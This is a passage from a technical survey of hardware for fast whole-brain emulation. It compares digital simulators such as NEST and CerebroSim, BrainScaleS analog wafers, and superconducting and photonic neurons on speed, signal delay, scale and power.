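different senders. In their test network, S was 117 million. Dividing S by the number of senders gives the number of synapses that an incoming spike finds on a thread:

| Neurons in the network | Synapses per sender on each thread |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | 940 |
| 117 million | 1.6 |
| 1 billion | 1.06 |

In the largest networks, almost every synapse requires a separate memory access at an unpredictable location. Caches help little because they work best when a program reads neighbouring data or reuses recent data.

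The original software made this worse because every thread read through all the incoming spikes to find its own. Pronold and colleagues instead divided the spikes among the threads, which sorted them by destination before delivering them. This halved the number of instructions in the delivery phase and cut the total run time by up to 40 per cent. They concluded that further progress would require less time spent waiting for memory.

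In the NEST test on 128 nodes, each node handled about 195,000 synaptic events per 0.1 ms of biological time, which took its 48 cores 1.6 ms. Each event therefore took about 0.4 µs of core time, including the time spent updating neurons. The microcircuit takes about 0.09 µs of core time per event on two AMD processors. The processors differ, but scattered memory access probably explains much of the gap.

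### Waiting for the slowest node

Nodes cannot finish exchanging spikes until the slowest of them has finished computing. Simulators usually count this wait as communication time, which makes the network look slower than it is. Lober and colleagues timed the same exchanges without a brain simulation and found they took much less time. The difference came mainly from nodes that finished early and waited for the rest, rather than from the network's latency or bandwidth.

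The nodes lose time when they synchronise because some finish computing before others, so faster cables or message software would recover little of that time. This finding challenges a long-standing belief that the synchronisation built into standard communication software is the bottleneck.

They explained the wait with a simple statistical model. Suppose the computing time per cycle follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The machine then needs on average

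μ + ξσ

per cycle, where ξ depends on the number of nodes, because a larger group is more likely to include a very slow one. For 128 nodes ξ is about 2.6, and for the 18,432 nodes that CerebroSim used it would be about 4.0. On this model the wait grows slowly with the size of the machine. Real computing times are less orderly. The average in the test was 1.6 ms, but one cycle took 18 ms on one of the nodes.

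### Frequent messages within an area, rare ones between areas

Lober and colleagues reduced the wait by putting each brain area on a single node. NEST normally spreads each area over the whole machine, so the shortest delays within areas force all the nodes to exchange spikes every 0.1 ms. In the new scheme, spikes within an area stay on its node. Connections between areas have delays of at least 1 ms in the model, so the nodes need to exchange spikes only once every ten cycles.

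When nodes exchange data less often, slow and fast cycles can cancel out. If the cycles were independent, the standard deviation of ten together would be only √10 times that of one, so the total wait should fall by 68 per cent. It fell by 48 per cent, because a slow node often stayed slow for thousands of cycles. Sending fewer, larger messages also cut the time spent moving data by 76 per cent, and keeping half of each neuron's synapses on one node made spike delivery 25 per cent faster. On 128 nodes, the time needed to simulate one biological second fell from 22.7 to 15.7 s.

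Real brain areas differ in size and activity, which makes the scheme less effective. In the full model of macaque visual cortex, the area V2 produces 68 per cent more spikes than the average area. On the supercomputer SuperMUC-NG, the node simulating V2 took 24 per cent longer per cycle than the average node, and the extra time other nodes spent waiting for it cancelled the gain. On JURECA-DC, whose nodes have more cores and newer processors, V2's node took only 7 per cent longer, and the simulation ran 42 per cent faster than with the usual scheme. Lober and colleagues suggest giving large areas several nodes each.

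The scheme also required the researchers to change the model by lengthening any delay shorter than 1 ms on connections between areas. They saw no noticeable effect on the network's activity, but an emulation would have to keep the original delays or show that the change was harmless. A smaller change might be enough, since most of the gain appeared once the shortest delay between areas was 0.5 ms.

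### Disagreement about the main bottleneck

For larger machines, Du, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations*, attribute the delay mainly to network congestion, which occurs when many processors send data to the same destination at once. They wrote that existing methods had not solved the communication problem for networks of more than 4 billion neurons. They place strongly connected neurons on the same graphics processor and divide the processors into groups. A message to another group goes through a "bridge" processor, which reduces the number of direct connections between processors. Lu and colleagues used the same approach in their simulation of 86 billion neurons, where it cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to about half.

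Measurements from *CerebroSim* show that the number of messages affects a simulation's speed. A process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of only 357 bytes. Network links work efficiently with packets of several kilobytes, so messages this small waste most of the bandwidth. CerebroSim bundles spikes that are going the same way and forwards them in a few hops, using the synaptic delays to send some of them early. The whole simulation ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than with standard communication routines, partly because each process no longer had to sort through spikes it did not need.

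These results are compatible because the studies used different machines and network sizes. Du and colleagues simulated 10 billion neurons on 2,000 graphics processors, and Lober and colleagues at most 17 million neurons on 128 nodes with ordinary processors. Lober and colleagues also point out that waiting mattered little in an earlier simulation of the macaque model on graphics processors, where all the processors finished at nearly the same time despite their different loads.

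The slowest step has also changed as software has improved. Early versions of NEST sent every spike to every process, and communication took most of the time. Once the simulator sent spikes only where they were needed, delivery became the slowest step. Faster delivery then made communication the slowest step again.

Even so, computing took most of the time in the test on 128 nodes. With the new scheme, ten cycles took 15.7 ms, of which the average node spent 13 ms computing. If communication had been instantaneous and no node had needed to wait, the simulation would still have run 13 times slower than real time.

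### Limits of physics and limits of practice

None of the runs with a published speed comes close to a physical limit. Each timestep in Lu and colleagues' simulation took at least 65 ms, which is 130,000 times the 0.5 µs that light takes to cross a 100 m machine room in an optical fibre. CerebroSim used about 1 per cent of the peak speed of its nodes, so the arithmetic units did not limit it either.

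The simulations ran slowly partly because the researchers mostly wanted the largest possible network, so they filled the memory of each processor. Lu and colleagues put an average of 6.1 million neurons on each graphics processor, 80 times as many as the microcircuit has. Golosio and colleagues made the construction of the macaque model 12 times faster but hardly sped up the simulation itself.

Better software has made simulations much faster on the same hardware. According to JARA, new data structures cut the time JUQUEEN took to simulate one second of biological time from 28.5 minutes to 5.2. Li rewrote the code that runs models from the Brian2 simulator, which made a simulation of the complete fruit-fly connectome (the map of all connections in the fly's brain) 5.4 times faster.

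Spreading the network over more hardware still helps at this scale. CerebroSim's whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit into memory, and it ran 3.8 times faster on four times as many. The gains began to shrink with a model of half a brain, which ran only 5.7 times faster after an eightfold increase to 18,432 nodes, because the computation on each node no longer took long enough to overlap fully with the communication between nodes. Each node still had about 2.3 million neurons, so this software would need faster communication long before it reached one neuron per processor.

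Message latency would become a serious constraint if the nodes became much faster. A single hop between LineShine nodes takes 1.07 µs, so a spike that needs three hops takes at least 3.2 µs. At 100× real time, a 0.1 ms timestep must finish in 1 µs. If each area's neurons were kept close together, so that distant nodes exchanged spikes only every 1 ms, those long-distance messages could take up to 10 µs. Spikes with short delays within an area would still have to arrive within 1 µs, which requires hardware that can simulate a whole area without sending messages across the supercomputer's network.

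## Accelerated analog hardware

An analog machine represents each neuron with a small electrical circuit whose voltage follows the neuron's equation, whereas a digital machine calculates the neuron's behavior. The analog circuit runs at whatever speed its components allow. BrainScaleS, built at Heidelberg University, runs at 10,000× real time on one silicon wafer, while the fastest digital simulation of the cortical microcircuit reaches 22.7×.

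### Why the circuits run fast

A cell membrane stores charge and slowly leaks it, like a capacitor with a resistor connected across it. Both follow the equation

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

where V is the voltage, C the capacitance, g the conductance of the leak, E the resting voltage and I the current from the synapses. After a disturbance the voltage returns to rest with a time constant of C/g. A neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens has a time constant of 20 ms. If a chip designer makes the capacitor a hundred times smaller and the leak ten times more conductive, the time constant becomes 20 µs. The voltage traces the same curve 1,000 times sooner.

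*Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes hardware in which each synapse stores its strength as a digital number. When a spike with the right address arrives, the synapse sends a current pulse of about 4 ns, with a height proportional to that strength, down a wire it shares with the neuron's other synapses. The currents add up on the wire, so no processor has to sum them. When the neuron's voltage crosses the threshold, its circuit resets and sends a digital spike.

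The circuits have no timesteps, so they don't need 10,000 sequential updates for each second of brain activity. They also all work at once, so their speed doesn't depend on the number of neurons. A more detailed neuron needs more circuitry but no more time. But spikes still have to travel between neurons, and to reproduce the original network faithfully, the designer has to shorten every delay by the same factor as the time constants.

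### Experiments on the wafer

The first BrainScaleS system uses an uncut wafer 20 cm across, with 384 chips, about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. In *From Clean Room to Machine Room*, Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023) tested it with a chain of neuron groups across the wafer, in which each group triggered the next.

In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024), Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues ran a reduced version of the cortical microcircuit. It had 7,712 neurons and 2.37 million synapses, a tenth of the original's neurons and less than 1 per cent of its synapses. Each neuron received about 310 connections instead of 3,900, so the researchers strengthened the remaining ones. They also lengthened synaptic time constants that were too short for the hardware and changed how synaptic currents depend on voltage. The firing rates were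 similar to those in a NEST simulation of the same altered model. The network was still stable after 53 minutes, which corresponded to more than a year of biological time.

The wafer delivered 162 billion synaptic events per second. If the whole system drew its maximum of 2 kW, it used about 12 nJ per event, though the true figure is probably lower.

The speed factor of 10,000× does not include setup time. Loading a network takes about a minute the first time. After that, adjusting the synapses and running 10 seconds of emulated activity takes about 10 seconds, though the network runs for only a millisecond of that. Short experiments therefore run at roughly real time, but this overhead would hardly matter for an emulation that ran for months.

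### A timed learning experiment

The second generation, BrainScaleS-2, runs at about 1,000 times real time. Each chip has 512 neuron circuits, 131,072 synapses and two digital processors that change synapse strengths. Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues demonstrated the system with five experiments in *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019).

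In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) had already measured how fast a prototype chip could learn. Its 32 neurons learned to keep a paddle under the ball in a simplified version of the video game Pong. In each of 50,000 rounds, the network ran for 200 ms of biological time, and then the chip's processor updated the synapses and moved the ball. The experiment took 25 seconds, including about 5 seconds of preparation. An equivalent simulation in NEST took 40 minutes on one core of a desktop processor.

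| Part of each round | Chip | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Network activity | 0.22 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Learning and game | 0.18 ms | about 50 ms |

Most of the software's time went to a learning script that nobody had optimised for speed, so the total overstates the chip's advantage. The chip ran the network alone about 20 times faster than the software did. Without the random noise that the researchers added to make learning possible, the software needed only 1.2 ms, which cuts the chip's advantage to a factor of 5.5. An ordinary processor can easily simulate a network of 32 neurons, and the gap should grow with larger networks.

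Learning also halved the chip's speed, from 1,000× real time to 500×, because the network had to wait for the digital processor. The chip took 0.4 ms to complete 200 ms of biological activity. The processor ran at 98 MHz, so at 1,000× it had only 98 clock cycles per millisecond of biological time. Analog sensors in the synapses reduce the processor's work by recording spike timing, but it still has to read the results and calculate the new synaptic strengths. A brain learns while it is active, so an emulation would need either processors that could keep pace with the neurons or a lower speed factor.

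### One circuit for every neuron

A digital processor can keep thousands of neurons in memory and update them in turn. An analog neuron's state is the charge on its own capacitor, which changes continuously, so neurons cannot share a circuit. The number of physical neuron circuits therefore limits the size of the network, as Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) note in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*.

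BrainScaleS hardware runs out of synapses before it runs out of neurons. Each BrainScaleS-2 neuron circuit accepts 256 synapses, while a neuron in the cortical microcircuit has about 3,880. Designers can join circuits to give a neuron more inputs, but joining the 16 needed to reach that number would leave only 32 neurons per chip. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips. The older wafer can join up to 64 circuits, giving a neuron up to 14,080 inputs, but according to Kauth and colleagues it holds only 4,000 to 5,000 neurons at 10,000 synapses each.

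Newer manufacturing processes may help analog hardware less than digital chips. BrainScaleS-2 uses a 65 nm process, and Heinemann and Schemmel point out that its analog core gains less from smaller transistors than its processors do. Schmidt and colleagues are more hopeful, but mainly because newer processes would allow more versatile circuits.

### Late spikes

A digital simulator can pause when a message is late, but an analog neuron's voltage keeps changing while the spike is on its way, so communication delay reduces accuracy instead of speed.

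*Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of 230 ns between an FPGA board that controls the wafer and a chip on it. At 10,000× real time, that is 2.3 ms of biological time. The board can compensate for the delay by sending recorded input early, but a spike from another neuron cannot leave before that neuron fires.

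The links also carry few spikes. Each chip can accept one spike every 56 ns, or about 1,780 per second of biological time, for up to 512 neurons. Vogginger and colleagues tested the links with spikes from a simulated network of 500 neurons that each fired about 40 times a second. Almost every spike arrived when they assigned 15 neurons to each chip, but 12.9 per cent were lost when they assigned 40.

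BrainScaleS-2 has a similar problem at a tenth of the speed. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 µs between four chips connected through FPGAs, or about 1 ms of biological time. That is acceptable for many networks, because a neuron's voltage typically takes around ten times as long to settle. But if two neurons on different chips had a biological delay of 0.1 ms, the machine would have to slow to about 77× real time to deliver every spike on time. The planned 120-chip system would add another 0.4 µs of delay.

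With direct links between chips, a spike would need at least 16 ns to reach the next chip in Heinemann and Schemmel's simulations, compared with 170 ns through the existing FPGA connection. At 1,000×, a spike could cross six such links in 0.1 ms of biological time. A square grid large enough for the microcircuit would measure about 48 chips on each side, and a spike would need 94 hops, or 1.5 µs, to go from corner to corner. The microcircuit's connections are random, so no arrangement of the neurons would make all the paths short.

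The wafer's ordinary network connection is too slow to deliver outside input at the accelerated rate, so the FPGA boards store the input in advance. One board can play back 3.5 hours of spikes from 1,000 neurons in 1.3 seconds. Stored input cannot change in response to the network's activity, so the Pong experiment simulated the game on the chip.

### Circuits that differ from one another

Manufacturing leaves small differences between circuits that should be identical. Calibration brought the prototype's time constants to within 5 per cent of their targets, but it cannot remove the electrical noise that makes a neuron's response to the same input vary. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, an emulation could tolerate this noise if it were smaller than the brain's own.

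The fixed differences are a bigger problem, because synapse strengths that work on one set of circuits may fail on another. Wunderlich and colleagues showed this by training the Pong network on uncalibrated neurons and then randomly reassigning the neurons' roles. The share of ball positions in which the paddle could catch the ball fell from 85 to 47 per cent, then recovered to 81 per cent after another 50,000 rounds of learning.

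An emulation would start with synapse strengths taken from a scanned brain and not tuned to the circuits. Letting it relearn might restore a simple skill but could also change the memories and habits it was supposed to preserve. Good calibration would reduce the damage. The hardware also stores strengths coarsely, with 16 possible values on the wafer and 64 on the BrainScaleS-2 prototype.

Designers largely fix the speed factor when they choose the size of the capacitors and the range of the conductances. Ilmberger and Schemmel say that users can lower BrainScaleS-2's speed within limits if spikes arrive too late. A large increase in speed would need new circuits, faster links and faster processors.

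### Analog and digital machines compared

The table compares the two analog experiments with the digital record for the full microcircuit.

| | BrainScaleS wafer | BrainScaleS-2 prototype | Four Graphcore processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed factor | 10,000× | 1,000×, or 500× with learning | 22.7× |
| Neurons | 7,712 | 32 | 77,000 |
| Synapses | 2.4 million | 1,024 | 300 million |
| Synaptic events per second | 162 billion | – | 22 billion |
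| Energy per synaptic event | about 12 nJ, whole system | – | 13 nJ, processors alone |
| Precision of synapse strengths | 4 bits | 6 bits | 32 bits |
| New neuron model | limited by the circuits | limited by the circuits | recompile in seconds |

The wafer's speed factor is 440 times higher than Graphcore's, but it delivers only about seven times as many synaptic events per second because its network is so much smaller. Senk and colleagues leave the wafer out of their speed chart for this reason. Still, digital machines stay far below its 10,000× even on tiny networks. For example, neuroAIx reached 124× with 77 neurons. The wafer also matches Graphcore's energy use, although it is made with a manufacturing process introduced in 1999.

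Digital machines are more faithful than analog hardware and easier to change. neuroAIx can repeat a simulation bit for bit, which helps researchers find errors, whereas noise makes every analog run different. Schmidt and colleagues recommend using the two together, with conventional simulators for exploring different networks, and analog hardware for long runs or many repetitions.

### From one wafer to a brain

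The wafer is good evidence that simple silicon neurons with their own synapses can run at 10,000 times real time for long periods. This counts against the idea that the neurons' equations limit an emulation to the speeds of digital simulators. It is much weaker evidence that a whole brain could run that fast, because the experiment used a small network that fitted on one wafer and did not learn.

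At 43 million synapses per wafer, the brain's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 3.5 million wafers. With its power supplies and control boards, each wafer occupies a module 50 cm square and 15 cm thick. Packed together without gaps, the modules would fill a cube about 50 m wide. Signal delay would limit a machine of that size to about 7,400 times real time, even if its neurons were laid out as they are in the brain.

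The existing electronics would lower that limit further. At 10,000×, the 230 ns delay between a wafer and its own control board equals 2.3 ms of biological time, almost as long as the fastest fibres take to carry a spike across the brain. To run a whole brain at the wafer's speed, engineers would have to fit far more synapses into each module and connect the wafers with much faster links.

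## Laboratory results on superconducting and photonic neurons

Neurons built from superconducting circuits or lasers can fire far faster than the silicon neurons of BrainScaleS, which run at up to 10,000× real time. Some have produced more than ten billion spikes a second in the laboratory. But each test involved only a few neurons, and the figures for brain-sized machines are their designers' projections.

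### How a Josephson junction fires

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) separated by a thin insulating barrier. Current crosses the barrier without any voltage until it exceeds a critical value. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) compares this critical current to the threshold voltage of a neuron.

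The electrons in each superconductor behave like a single wave, and the junction's state depends on the difference in phase, φ, between the two waves. Crotty, Schult and Segall (2010), in *Josephson junction simulation of neurons*, use the equation

i = φ″ + Γφ′ + sin φ

where i is the current as a fraction of the critical value and Γ measures damping. A pendulum with drag obeys the same equation if something twists it at the pivot. A weak twist tilts the pendulum, and a strong one keeps it spinning. A suitable brief twist swings it over the top once, after which it settles down again. The junction's voltage is proportional to how fast φ changes, so one full turn produces one short voltage pulse. The pulse always has the same area, equivalent to about 2 millivolts for 1 picosecond.

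Crotty and colleagues designed a neuron with two junctions in a loop. When the input current is large enough, the first junction switches and magnetic flux builds up in the loop, much as sodium ions raise a real neuron's voltage. The flux then makes the second junction switch, which drains the loop, as potassium ions do in a cell. The neuron can hardly fire again until the loop has drained. In simulations, a spike took about 50 picoseconds, which allows 20 billion spikes a second, compared with about 1,000 for a mammalian neuron.

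Segall, LeGro and colleagues built two such neurons and tested them at 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium (*Synchronization dynamics on the picosecond timescale in coupled Josephson junction neurons*, 2016). Each neuron sent pulses to the other through an axon made of a line of 20 junctions, followed by an adjustable synapse. Supplied with a steady current, both neurons fired at 25 to 30 GHz and used about 10⁻¹⁷ J per spike, not counting refrigeration. They fired either together or alternately, and adjusting the synapses switched them between the two patterns. The pulses were too fast to record directly, so the researchers merged copies of them onto one line and measured the frequency there, which was about 29 GHz when the neurons fired together and about twice that when they alternated.

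The paper's headline figure of more than 70,000 is how much faster the chip was than digital methods, not than a brain. The chip took 51 minutes to map how the two neurons behaved under different settings, while a digital calculation took 60 hours to produce a map with a thousandth as many points.

Crotty and colleagues estimated that one chip could hold 10,000 neurons, based on existing chips with 20,000 junctions. That allows two junctions per neuron and leaves none for axons or synapses. Segall and colleagues tested a circuit with 24 junctions per neuron, including two for each neuron's only synapse. With 1,000 such synapses per neuron, a 20,000-junction chip would hold about ten neurons.

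The synapses in this test did not learn, although Segall and colleagues thought learning would be straightforward to add. *Learning dynamics on the picosecond timescale in a superconducting synapse structure* (2025) addresses that problem. Designs for whole tasks are still very small. *Neuromorphic signal processing with superconducting wirelet neurons* (2026), for example, describes a system that recognises handwritten digits with three neurons.

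### Lasers that behave like neurons

Under suitable conditions, an excitable laser behaves as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. One section of the laser amplifies light, and another absorbs weak light but becomes transparent when the light is strong. Engineers supply slightly too little current for the laser to shine on its own. A single weak input fades, but several in quick succession can produce enough light to make the absorbing section transparent. The laser then releases its stored energy in one short pulse and cannot fire again until the energy has built back up.

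*SIMPEL* (2014) presents a circuit model of laser neurons and puts their dynamics about eight orders of magnitude faster than those of biological neurons. Measured firing rates imply a smaller advantage. In *A Laser Spiking Neuron in a Photonic Integrated Circuit* (2020), Nahmias, Peng and colleagues built a laser neuron from standard optical chip components and tested it at Princeton. Two light detectors convert incoming pulses into current, one to excite the laser and one to inhibit it. In the network they propose, each neuron sends pulses at its own wavelength, so many neurons can share one waveguide (a channel that carries light across a chip). Tunable filters set the strength of each connection.

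The test used eight wavelengths. The neuron's output pulses lasted 0.2 to 0.3 ns even when the input pulses were longer, which would keep spikes from blurring as they pass from neuron to neuron. The version with an output amplifier used 0.26 W, or 0.26 nJ per spike at a billion spikes a second. Nahmias and colleagues also put the energy for weighting and adding one input at 260 femtojoules, but this assumes 200 wavelengths, and with eight it would be 6.5 picojoules. The amplifier takes most of the power and draws it whether or not the neuron fires, so 86 billion such neurons would need 22 GW.

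Newer lasers use much less energy. Brunner, Shastri and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, list a laser on silicon that fires more than 10 billion times a second and uses a few femtojoules per spike. They also note that existing circuits contain at most a few neurons and that few experiments have tested whether one spiking laser can drive several others.

The number of lasers on a chip has since grown. *Hardware-aware Lightweight Photonic Spiking Neural Network for Pattern Classification* (2025) describes a chip measuring 4 by 0.3 mm with 16 lasers, which can pulse at up to about 5 GHz. The lasers process 16 channels in parallel but do not form a network. *Spiking Photonic Neurons Based on Two-Section InP Quantum-Well Lasers Integrated on Silicon* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the electrical supply switched individual lasers between integrate-and-fire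 behaviour and a mode that responds to inputs at a particular rhythm.

Some demonstrations need only one laser. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) mentions an obstacle-avoidance system based on the firing rate of a single laser, and Brunner and colleagues describe a network in which one laser acts as each neuron in turn. Sharing a laser this way saves hardware but gives up the speed advantage, as sharing a processor among neurons does.

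### Superconducting neurons that communicate by light

Shainline, Buckley and colleagues (2016), in *Superconducting optoelectronic circuits for neuromorphic computing*, proposed using superconducting circuits for computation and light for communication. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the version described by Primavera and Shainline (2021), in *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware*, a spike would travel as follows:

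1. A neuron that reaches its threshold switches on a tiny light-emitting diode (LED).
2. A waveguide divides the light among the neuron's synapses.
3. At each synapse, a photon makes a superconducting nanowire briefly resistive, which diverts the wire's current into a Josephson circuit.
4. The circuit adds current to a superconducting loop. The amount depends on a second loop, whose circulating current stores the synapse's strength.
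5. The receiving neuron adds up the currents from its synapses and fires if the total is high enough.

The detectors miss some photons, so each synapse must receive about seven per spike on average to register 99 per cent of spikes. Synapses in the brain typically transmit only 5 to 80 per cent.

The NIST group has built synapses, dendrites (a neuron's input branches), memory cells and optical links. The 2025 roadmap does not list a complete neuron, so there is no measured firing rate or energy per spike. Josephson neurons without optical links might reach 100 GHz, but with optical links, the nanowires that detect photons would limit the speed. The most reliably manufactured nanowires detect only about 20 million photons a second, and the fastest detect about a billion.

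The table compares these devices. The last column gives each device's maximum rate divided by 1,000 spikes a second, roughly the most a biological neuron can produce.

| Device | Neurons tested | Maximum rate | Energy per spike | Implied speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson neurons | 2, connected | 25–30 GHz | 10⁻¹⁷ J, without cooling | 25–30 million |
| Princeton laser neuron | 1 | about 5 GHz | 0.26 nJ at 1 GHz | 5 million |
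| Laser with feedback on silicon | 1 | over 10 GHz | a few fJ | over 10 million |
| Sixteen-laser chip | 16, side by side | about 5 GHz | – | 5 million |
| NIST design | none complete | 20 MHz, set by detectors | – | 20,000 |

These are component ratios, which ignore the time a signal needs to cross a large network.

### Why a faster network must be smaller

Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, derived a limit on the size of a network from the speed of its signals. Brain regions coordinate their activity through rhythms of synchronised firing, and the rhythms that span the whole cortex are slow, at about 4 to 8 cycles a second. He argued that a network can act as a unit only if a signal can cross it within one cycle. For signals of speed v and a rhythm of frequency f, the greatest width is

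d ≤ v / f

If the neurons form a flat sheet and each is w wide, the number that can take part is

N = (v / (w·f))²

Shainline tested the formula on the human cortex. With signals at 2 m/s, a rhythm of 6 Hz and neurons 2.4 µm wide on average, the formula gives 19 billion neurons, close to the actual 16 billion. The close match depends on the choice of 6 Hz, though, since rhythms from 4 to 8 Hz give estimates from 43 billion down to 11 billion.

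With signals at the speed of light, a network with a rhythm of 1 MHz could be 300 m wide, about the size of a large data centre. Optoelectronic synapses are about 19 µm wide, compared with 0.024 µm for the cortex when its area is divided among all its synapses. But light travels 150 million times faster than signals in the cortex. Shainline concluded that an optical network with the brain's rhythms could have about ten billion times as many synapses as the cortex. By his formula, a network with the same number of synapses as the cortex could instead run about 190,000 times faster.

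Shainline's limit is too loose for an emulation, because the fastest spikes must cross the machine within the equivalent of about 2.5 ms of brain time, not the 167 ms of a 6 Hz cycle. The table compares this limit with the signal-delay limit for a machine laid out like the brain.

| Speed factor | 6 Hz rhythm becomes | Greatest width, Shainline | Greatest width, every spike on time |
|---|---|---|---|
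| 1,000× | 6 kHz | 50 km | 375 m |
| 100,000× | 600 kHz | 500 m | 3.75 m |
| 1,000,000× | 6 MHz | 50 m | 38 cm |
| 25,000,000× | 150 MHz | 2 m | 1.5 cm |

A whole-brain machine could run at the speed of the Josephson neurons only if it were a tenth as wide as the brain, but its parts are far larger than the brain's. The neurons' full speed could therefore be useful only in small networks. A whole-brain machine could use slower neurons with better connections and run just as fast.

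### Cooling and light sources

Superconducting circuits need refrigeration. In theory, a refrigerator needs at least (300 − 4)/4 = 74 W to remove 1 W of heat at 4 K and release it at 300 K. Primavera and Shainline put the best large systems at a little under 400 W and assume 1,000 W to be cautious.

Cold detectors need much less light than room-temperature ones, which helps offset the energy used for cooling. A room-temperature detector that drives a transistor directly needs about 5,000 photons, or 0.7 fJ. Seven photons at a cold detector carry 0.0009 fJ, which becomes 0.9 fJ with cooling included. The two therefore use about the same energy if their light sources are equally efficient. Shainline expected cold operation to use less, because some light sources become up to a hundred times more efficient at low temperatures.

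The light source is the weakest part of the design. Primavera and Shainline report that LEDs based on defects in silicon, which are attractive because they are easy to put on chips, turned only about a millionth of the electrical energy into light. If the optical links were 1 per cent efficient, each synaptic event would take about 100 fJ, including cooling. An emulation running at 100,000×, with each of the brain's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses carrying one spike per second of brain time, would then need 1.5 MW for communication. At an efficiency of one in a million, it would need 15 GW. Proponents point to optical measurements that suggest silicon emitters could improve by orders of magnitude, and to other semiconductors that already emit light well but are harder to combine with silicon.

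Converting the electrical signal to light is difficult as well. Josephson circuits work at about a millivolt, but an LED needs about a volt. NIST researchers raised the voltage with a superconducting switch that becomes highly resistive when a small pulse heats it. In the test, the switch drove an LED on a separate chip, but only 10,000 times a second because the LED was so inefficient. The proposed machines would need up to 10 million spikes a second.

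### Memory, size and connections

A superconducting loop 5 µm square can store more than a thousand levels of synaptic strength, but the whole synapse would be about 30 µm across. Primavera and Shainline argue that the loops' size, which makes them impractical for ordinary computer memory, matters less when each synapse has its own memory beside it. They also say that the loops do not wear out. A synapse running 10,000 times faster than the brain would change strength about 10¹¹ times over several decades, more than many other types of memory can survive. But the loops lose their contents if they warm up, so an emulation would have to copy its synaptic strengths elsewhere before any repair or lose whatever the person had learned since the last copy.

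Optical parts cannot shrink much below the wavelength of light, which is 1.5 µm in the NIST design. *Principles of Neuromorphic Photonics* (2018) acknowledges this limit but estimates that a laser-based network would take up about as much area as some electronic networks of the time. It also calculates that the laser-based network would do about 1,000 times as many operations a second as the chips on the BrainScaleS wafer.

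Light is most useful for connecting one neuron to thousands of others. Each extra electrical wire adds capacitance that slows the signal, and Shainline puts the practical limit for direct electrical connections at about ten. The number of photons in a pulse of light limits how many synapses it can reach. At seven photons per synapse, reaching 1,000 synapses takes 7,000 photons. Receiving thousands of inputs is harder. Josephson neurons can take only about 100 if each input must be able to trigger a spike by itself. The NIST group avoids this limit by letting synapses send stronger, graded signals that add up. Laser neurons need a separate wavelength for each input, and Nahmias and colleagues expect a maximum of several hundred inputs, far below the 7,000 synapses of a typical cortical neuron.

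Giving every connection its own optical path removes the queues that slow digital machines, but largely fixes the wiring at manufacture. An emulation would need either wafers made for one particular brain or enough spare paths to represent any brain and any new connections it forms.

### From a few devices to 10¹⁴ synapses

The NIST group's projections have become more ambitious. In 2021 Primavera and Shainline thought a brain-scale system could run 10,000 times faster than biology on 10 MW. The 2025 roadmap describes 10 billion neurons in a cube 2 m wide, running more than 100,000 times faster than biology on 1 MW or less. Signal delay would limit a machine of that size to about 190,000 times biological speed, so the projected speed is physically possible.

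However, the machine would have fewer connections than a human brain. The roadmap projects a million neurons and a billion synapses on each wafer, so 10 billion neurons would have only 10¹³ synapses. Matching the brain's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses would take 150,000 wafers. At the same density, they would fill a cube about 5 m wide, and signal delay would lower the maximum speedup to about 75,000×. Each wafer would also need about eight layers of Josephson circuits, but by 2021 laboratories had stacked two.

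Tests on a few devices are good evidence that a Josephson neuron can fire in tens of picoseconds and that a laser can add up inputs, apply a threshold and restore the shape of a pulse. As on BrainScaleS, adding more neurons would not slow these processes down.

Small tests provide much less evidence about manufacturing and control. Segall and colleagues used seven adjustable currents for two neurons and had to set them carefully before the neurons would synchronise. Separate supplies for 10¹⁴ synapses would be impossible, so the circuits would have to share currents and still behave alike. Of the most reliable type of nanowire detector, 99.7 per cent worked. At that rate a brain-sized machine would have 450 billion faulty synapses, and nobody knows whether an emulation could tolerate them. Crotty and colleagues warn that the number of wires into the refrigerator limits how many neurons anyone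 can monitor, which would make it hard to check an emulation or copy its memories.

The NIST group's next goal is a chip with 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, a thousandth as many synapses as the cortical microcircuit. The chip would test whether light sources, detectors, memory and Josephson circuits can work together on one chip.

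## Engineering calculations of power, cooling and machine size

A fast emulation needs a small machine so that signals travel shorter distances. But an emulation that runs *a* times faster gives off about *a* times as much heat per second, because it does the same work in less time, and removing heat takes space. DeBenedictis (2004) analysed this conflict in *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game* for the physics simulations that US weapons laboratories run. In his model, the designer spreads out the parts of an overheating computer until its surface has room for enough coolant. One air-cooled design grew from a cube 0.1 m wide to one 300 m wide. Past a certain point, extra processors added no speed because their heat made the machine larger and lengthened its signal delays.

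### Power at each speed

An emulation's power is

synapses × events per synapse per second × energy per event × speed factor

If an emulation has 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, slightly more than the earlier figure of 1.5 × 10¹⁴, and one event per synapse per second of brain time, it draws 2.2 MW when run in real time at the 13 nJ per event that Schöfmann and colleagues measured. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical machine as efficient as the brain.

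| Speed factor | At 13 nJ per event | At the brain's own 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.2 MW | 20 W |
| 100× | 220 MW | 2 kW |
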